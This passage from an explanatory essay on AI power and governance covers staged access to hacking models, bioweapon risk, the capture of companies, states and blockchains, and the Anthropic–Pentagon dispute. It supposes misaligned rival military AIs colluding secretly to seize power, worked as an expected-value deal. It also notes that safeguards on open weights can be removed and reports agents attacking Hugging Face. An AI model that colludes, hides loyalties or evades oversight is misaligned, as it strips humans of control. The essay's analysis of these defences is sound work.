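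The comparison makes the program look worse than it is. Maintainers can't fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet told them about, and only 7,349 of the findings were public. The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched when the ledger showed 202. None of these figures include flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products.

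Still, finding flaws has become much easier than dealing with them. Someone has to check that each flaw is real, decide how serious it is, write a fix and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else. Claude's assessments aren't always reliable. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. The Atlantic Council describes maintainers as close to the limit of what they can handle.

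#### How long a head start lasts

Users also have to install a fix before it protects them. In October 2026 Linux developers fixed a serious flaw that attackers could exploit remotely. Two major versions of Linux were still vulnerable at the end of the month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

Suppose attackers need one month with a powerful model to find a flaw, while defenders need five months to find it, fix it and get the fix installed. If both get the model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaw for four months. A three-month head start for defenders cuts that to one month. But even a long head start doesn't help if nobody has time to write the fix.

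The head start may also be getting shorter. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working attacks on a standard Linux desktop for about $1,300 each. Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the new deadline begins in January. The shorter deadline should push maintainers to hurry, but attackers will also learn about some flaws before they are fixed.

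#### Did staged access work?

Staged access worked well for organizations like Mozilla that have the staff to fix their own software. It helped volunteers much less, because they needed time and money more than a better way to find flaws. Publishing the model in April wouldn't have solved that shortage, and it would have given attackers the same tool. Open-source projects can now apply to a fund for help with repairs, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*.

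VulnCheck knows of only two cases in which attackers have exploited any of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, but victims don't notice every attack, and nobody knows how many there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos publicly. The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. If he's right, withholding it protected people less than Anthropic suggests. However, AISI's results show that it was better at a different skill, carrying out a long attack.

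The program also let Anthropic, a private company, decide who could defend themselves with its best model. Anthropic has since opened its newest models to more security teams, in three tiers. The company and the US government jointly vet members of the least restricted tier, so a foreign electric utility may need Washington's approval to protect its own grid with the strongest tools. This is a good reason to widen access quickly, but not a strong one for giving everyone access on the first day. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that the company did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

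### Why biology is different

A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers within hours at almost no extra cost, although some machines are hard to update and some never get the fix. Owners can also disconnect an infected computer, wipe it and restore its files from a backup.

A released pathogen copies itself, but scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to each person. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December, by which time about 1.5 million people had reportedly died. AI might shorten the design stage, but trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time, and the virus can mutate in the meantime.

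Wide access to AI therefore helps defenders less in biology. They get the most protection from measures that work before anyone has identified the germ, such as the air filters Buterin recommends, and someone has to install those in advance.

#### A trial with 153 novices

It's less clear how much AI helps someone make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment, an eight-week randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless research virus as the goal. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off.

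Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when asked for specific genetic sequences and materials.

Because only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is consistent with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues afterward added an analysis combining all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on nearly every intermediate step.

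In mid-2025, a chatbot didn't turn many beginners into competent virologists. This result is weaker evidence about late-2026 models, which may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and might gain more from AI.

Governments could restrict some laboratory materials without restricting AI. The monitored DNA suppliers Bostrom describes could refuse a dangerous order whether the customer had help from Claude, an open model or a textbook. Such controls would make it less risky to let many people use powerful AI, but they would depend on suppliers everywhere cooperating.

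### Safeguards on open weights

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have repeatedly found that when a model's weights are open, extra training removes much of this tendency to refuse, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. People often share altered versions of popular open models soon after the originals are released.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse because the model never learned it. But a determined user might supply the missing material, and leaving out too much could make the model less useful to legitimate scientists.

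Naam points out that many attackers now use closed commercial models by tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. But the company that runs the model can notice the trick, ban the user and fix the weakness for everyone.

So far, the lag of open models has worked like unplanned staged access. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, which is long enough for Mozilla to fix its browser. A similar lag in biology would be shorter than the eleven months it took to get a COVID-19 vaccine. That is a good reason to be more cautious about publishing the weights of models that could help people make pathogens than those of models that are good at finding software flaws.

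### If rival AI systems cooperate

Wide access could also end badly without any human attacker, because AI systems might collude. Cotra suggests that if the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments from power, even if they had different goals.

Two AI systems could both benefit from a deal to take power together. Suppose each would have a 10% chance of succeeding alone, but together they would have a 50% chance and would share control equally. Each system's expected share of control would then rise from 10% to 25%. They would still need a way to communicate secretly and some reason to trust each other. Governments could make this harder by limiting contact between the systems and rewarding either one for reporting that the other had proposed a deal.

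The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated without human supervision, but they all belonged to OpenAI. There is no comparable case involving rival states' systems. If there were, each government would find it very hard to switch off its own AI, because it would be defenseless if the other side kept its AI running.

### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could take power from people even if no AI system ever plotted against them. Like Ball, they think governments have served people reasonably well partly because governments depended on people, and they apply this to the economy and culture too. As AI takes over from workers, customers and artists, institutions may keep running but have less reason to serve people.

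If a company has a manager approve every major decision, and a rival that lets AI decide within seconds is faster and cheaper, the first company has to copy the rival or lose its customers. Governments face the same choice with their armies and officials. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do.

Each change can make the next one easier. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politicians, who can then pass laws that favor more automation. AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment could persuade people that this is normal. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could eventually become irreversible.

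This is a serious problem for Naam's plural AI, because more competition could make it happen faster. How well each model obeyed its owner might not matter, since every owner would face the same pressure to hand over decisions.

But people might keep more influence than the argument suggests. While voters still have political power, they could tax AI companies and share the money, and the law could require human judges or generals to make certain decisions. People would also have their own AI advisers to explain what was happening and help them organize. A gradual change leaves more time for these measures than a coup does. However, a country that insists on slower human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't.

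Bostrom's framework includes dangers of this kind, in which many people each do what makes sense for them and the combined result is a disaster. Watching individuals more closely wouldn't help much, because nobody is hiding anything. Countries would need to agree on which decisions to keep in human hands and check that their rivals kept to the agreement. A single world authority could impose such a rule more easily, but it too would have little need for people's cooperation if AI did most of its work.

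## Which arrangement is hardest to capture?

Capture happens when a small group gains effective control of a body meant to serve many. It has happened to companies, states and blockchain networks, though not yet with a superintelligence at stake. If AI makes leaders less dependent on other people, it matters a great deal whether anyone can stop a leader who ignores the rules. It is therefore useful to compare the arrangements by who can see what the leaders are doing, who can remove them, and what happens if they break the rules.

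### Companies

In 2023 a non-profit board designed to resist capture controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

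The directors also had little information about what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, later said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Many employees may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, since it never explained its decision well. They also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had the legal right to remove its chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without the employees who wanted him back.

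Competition weakened the board's position because Microsoft's offer gave the employees somewhere to go. When there are many developers, staff can leave a bad leader, but they can also threaten to leave if the board removes him. That threat would matter less if AI systems did most of the work. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without losing the workforce, as long as the AI systems obeyed the board rather than him.

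OpenAI had planned to free its business from its non-profit's control, but gave that up in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. After the company restructured that October, the non-profit held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The non-profit can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. However, most of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The attorneys general are more independent, since voters elect them and OpenAI doesn't pay them.

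A company can easily change rules it wrote itself. Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It didn't need anyone outside the company to agree. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

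Nine months later Anthropic postponed a training run although no rule required it to, so dropping the promise hadn't made the company reckless. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer who stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a chief executive with worse motives could use the same argument, and outsiders now have to rely on the company's judgment each time.

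Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose a majority of the directors. The company said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

### States

Elected leaders who want to stay in power rarely discard the constitution all at once. *Backsliding* (2021), a study of sixteen countries by the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, found that leaders typically gain control of the legislature, then weaken the courts, the media and other checks one step at a time.

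In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. That was enough to rewrite the constitution without any other party, so Orbán could usually change a rule instead of breaking it. His government soon lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the change in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

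Voters can still partly reverse the capture of a government. Poland's Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing the courts under its influence, then lost its majority in the 2023 election. Elections have a much better record of removing leaders than OpenAI's board does. But eight years is far longer than an intelligence explosion might take.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to make this kind of takeover easier. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they have too few officials. With cheap AI workers, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offenses and leave allies alone. Davidson and colleagues also cite research linking coups to political turmoil, which AI could cause by putting many people out of work.

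The US government can also be hard to observe. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk and the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. Three watchdog groups sued over its secrecy. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, including emails and text messages. She hasn't decided whether the panel broke the law on advisory committees.

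Congress may also find it harder to get information. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work and to work with the White House on the response. The directive matters more now that Democrats are about to take over both chambers. Still, outsiders sued the Pentagon over its emails within five weeks of the panel's creation. They would have had a harder time getting the records of a private company's board.

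### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The best recent evidence on whether a company can limit a government's use of AI comes from a dispute that began in the fall of 2025. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

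On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that can exclude a firm from defense contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He said the department had many other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that it had not yet heard directly from the department or the White House about the state of the talks.

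The Pentagon's supporters make a serious argument, explained in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that officials accountable to the president and the public should make decisions about war. A supplier who can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and described its two exceptions as limits on broad kinds of use. But accountability to the president does little to reassure people who fear that a president might use AI to seize power.

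Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing them. She permanently blocked the designation at issue in her case, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he declared it a threat, and that the department kept pursuing a contract with the company afterward.

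The federal appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September a panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized.

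On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but not out of the rest of the federal government.

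Going to court did expose the government's reasons. Officials had to hand over their records, and their entire justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. But the California ruling also showed how little control Anthropic had. Its limits were contract terms, and it couldn't directly see how the military used Claude or technically prevent a forbidden use. It could only refuse to sell, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The company's veto in Bostrom's dual veto is therefore weak unless rival companies refuse too.

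### A coalition of states

The European Union offers some evidence about whether a coalition of democracies can discipline a member. It can suspend a country's voting rights only after all the other members agree that the country has seriously and persistently violated the union's values. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other, so neither lost its vote.

Withholding money worked somewhat better. In 2022 the EU froze billions of euros intended for Hungary, and it released about €10 billion in December 2023, after Hungary changed some of its laws on the courts. An AI coalition would have less power over the United States than the EU had over Hungary, because the United States might eventually stop needing its partners' chipmaking equipment.

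### Blockchain networks

Goertzel admits that preventing capture of his network is an unsolved problem, and blockchain organizations have already struggled with it. Most of them give each digital token one vote. In 2022 Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain transactions, examined ten major ones and found that in several, less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes.

Low turnout makes capture cheaper still. In July 2024 token holders at Compound, a lending service that runs on the Ethereum network, voted on a proposal to move 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, into a fund created by a group of large holders. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. With ten million tokens in existence, the turnout was

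(682,191 + 633,636) ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 13%.

The winning side needed less than 7% of all the tokens. Other holders objected, and the group later agreed to cancel the plan. Everyone could see the proposal and the votes, which is more than outsiders usually learn about a company, but too few token holders still voted.

An attacker can even borrow the votes needed to take control. In April 2022, someone took out a loan of about $1 billion, used it to get a two-thirds majority in a project called Beanstalk, voted to take the project's money, and repaid the loan, all within one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, though the software followed its rules exactly. A waiting period between buying tokens and voting with them would have stopped this attack, but it would not stop a buyer who was willing to wait.

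Members of a captured network can copy it and leave out the captor's holdings, a remedy that citizens and shareholders lack. In 2020 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social media network, along with a large stock of tokens. When the network's elected operators blocked him from using the tokens, he replaced those operators with the help of exchanges that voted with their customers' deposits. Many users then copied the network, left out Sun's tokens and carried on under the name Hive.

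Goertzel's plan to make his network hard to copy would take away much of this remedy. If the most valuable part of Hyperon exists only as pieces spread over many machines, a minority that objects to the network's leaders can't leave with a working copy. A large enough group of machine owners could, but a group that large might not need to leave. It will therefore be difficult to make the network both hard to steal and easy to leave.

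#### The break with Ocean Protocol

Goertzel's alliance has already lost a founding member. On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from the company behind the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and resigned. Both sides confirm this. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* quotes Ocean's statement that the withdrawal was "effective immediately". Ocean also invited exchanges to relist its separate token. The alliance's board said it was seeking legal advice about the consequences of the withdrawal.

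The former partners disagree about who was at fault. Forkast reports that Ocean blames pressure from Fetch.ai, another founder of the alliance. Fetch.ai's chief executive accused Ocean of unauthorized and opaque transfers, and offered a $250,000 bounty related to them. According to Unchained, an analysis by Bubblemaps suggests that Ocean converted 661 million of its tokens into about 286 million FET, the alliance's token. Nearly 270 million of those FET had gone to the exchange Binance or a private trading firm by 14 October. These remain allegations, because the blockchain records where tokens went but not who decided to move them or whether they had the right to.

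Here too, the public could see the transactions but not the decisions behind them. The alliance's members ran it through an ordinary company with directors they appointed, and Ocean could leave overnight whatever other FET holders thought. Such an easy exit makes it harder for one partner to trap the others, but it also makes safety rules harder to enforce, because a member who dislikes a rule can leave.

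### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans have little confidence in either companies or the government to handle AI well. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. The median share who trusted their own country was 55%, compared with 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU figure is mildly encouraging for a coalition, but the US figure is discouraging for anyone who expects the rest of the world to accept an American project.

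These surveys are large and careful, but their questions were about regulating AI, not commanding a superintelligence, and didn't cover decentralized networks. They are reasonable evidence that people would be suspicious of a company or a foreign government in charge, but little evidence of which of the five answers people would choose.

### Safeguards for whoever is in charge

Because no arrangement is safe by itself, Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards that could apply to any of them. Some are rules for AI systems, which companies can put in documents like OpenAI's Model Spec or in their contracts with governments. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around a developer's security, or give an AI system a secret loyalty. Secret loyalties need their own rule because creating one may not be illegal.

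No single person should be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or need approval from several senior officials. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader can more easily abolish a rule that slows legitimate work, because he can truthfully say it gets in the way.

#### Enforcing the rules inside a company

Companies would need technical measures to enforce these rules. A request for lobbying advice or a search for software flaws can look innocent, and a plot might become apparent only over many conversations. Companies should therefore keep logs and have people review them for patterns. Reviewing logs works only if the plotter needs many harmful answers, and a plotter with an armed robot might need it to obey just one illegal order.

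The measures also have to work against a company's most senior people. Different teams could control different stages of a model's development, with a second person reviewing every code change. After training, the company could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one weight, and store copies in several places. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had tampered with the model since then. The model could still have acquired secret loyalties before it was fingerprinted, so auditors would have to look for them, ideally with access to the training code and its change history.

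Engineers often give a model extra training for ordinary research experiments, and any such training could remove its safeguards. Davidson and colleagues don't have a full solution to this problem.

#### Who gets which capabilities

They want to share AI capabilities widely enough that nobody has them alone, but not so widely that terrorists get them:

- Most people should have access to AI that is good at strategy. If that proves too dangerous, employees, auditors and politicians from every party should still have it.
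- People who protect important computer systems should get AI that is good at hacking before others do.
- A company's employees and outside auditors should be able to use its best AI for AI research, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for them to find.
- AI that designs weapons should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

They also suggest that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

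#### Several suppliers for the army

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several companies so that one company's secret loyalty can't spread through all of them. Whether this helps depends on how many machines a coup needs. Suppose an army buys a third of its robots from each of three companies, and each company independently has a 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty to its own chief executive. If a coup needs the robots from at least two companies, and the executives involved would work together, the chance that enough robots are compromised is

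3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%.

With a single supplier it would be 10%. But if one-third of the robots is enough for a coup, the chance rises to

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

Having several suppliers is therefore safer only if the others can stop any one supplier's machines. The three companies would also have to be independent in practice. Davidson and colleagues note that separate suppliers could still share a weakness if they all used the same developer's AI to build their systems.

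#### Cotra's two rules

One of the two legal requirements Cotra favors would make AI companies sell outsiders any model they use internally. The law would have to limit the price and guarantee enough computing power, or a company could technically offer its best model while preventing outsiders from using it much.

She would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model differently. Both requirements depend on outside inspectors. If the White House chose the inspectors, her rules would restrain companies better than they restrained the president.

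### What a determined leader could cancel

Some safeguards need only a chief executive's signature to disappear, while others would require the help of people with a reason to object.

| Safeguard | Could a company's chief executive cancel it? | Could a head of government cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own rules for its models | Yes, unless a law or contract requires them | Not directly, but the government could threaten the company or change suppliers |
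| Outside audits | Yes, if they are voluntary | Perhaps, by citing national security |
| Approval by several people inside the company | Only if those people agree or he can replace them | Perhaps, if the government takes over the company |
| Several suppliers of military AI | No | Yes, unless the legislature requires it |
| Selling models used internally | Not legally, but he could hide a model | Perhaps, by classifying a model as secret |
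| Training AI to obey the law first | Only secretly, if inspectors miss it | Perhaps, by changing the law or who interprets it |

Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful about contracts, arguing that a government can't on its own change the terms of service for its AI. Strictly speaking, the dispute with Anthropic supports them, because Anthropic never signed the new terms. But Hegseth could still threaten to compel the company, punish it when it refused and turn to other vendors. A contract protects against a government much better if every leading company insists on the same terms, or if a law requires them.

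Anthropic could have had more control by building its limits into Claude. But if the September ruling stands, the Pentagon may find it easier to label a company that does this a risk. An AI that refuses only illegal orders would in theory satisfy a demand for "all lawful uses", but it might consider an order illegal when the Pentagon's lawyers don't, and the Pentagon could treat that refusal as a defect. Congress could prevent this by requiring military AI to refuse certain orders, which would make those refusals part of what the Pentagon was buying.

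Training AI to obey the law is a strong defense against an illegal coup, whether a general or a chief executive leads it. It is much weaker against a leader like Orbán, who had the votes to change the law. An obedient AI civil service would have processed the judges' early retirements. Courts might later overturn such a law, but AI officials could carry out many orders under it before the courts ruled.

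Even safeguards that a leader could cancel may prevent some coups. Davidson and colleagues expect many would-be rulers to be opportunists, who would act if they had easy access to an unrestricted AI but wouldn't spend years removing obstacles first. Canceling a safeguard would also alert other people. If a chief executive had to abolish a review committee before he could misuse a model, its members would at least know that something had changed.

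That warning is useful only while the people who notice can still act on it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI systems could replace them. A company that followed this advice would be paying employees it no longer needed, and its competitors might not be doing the same.
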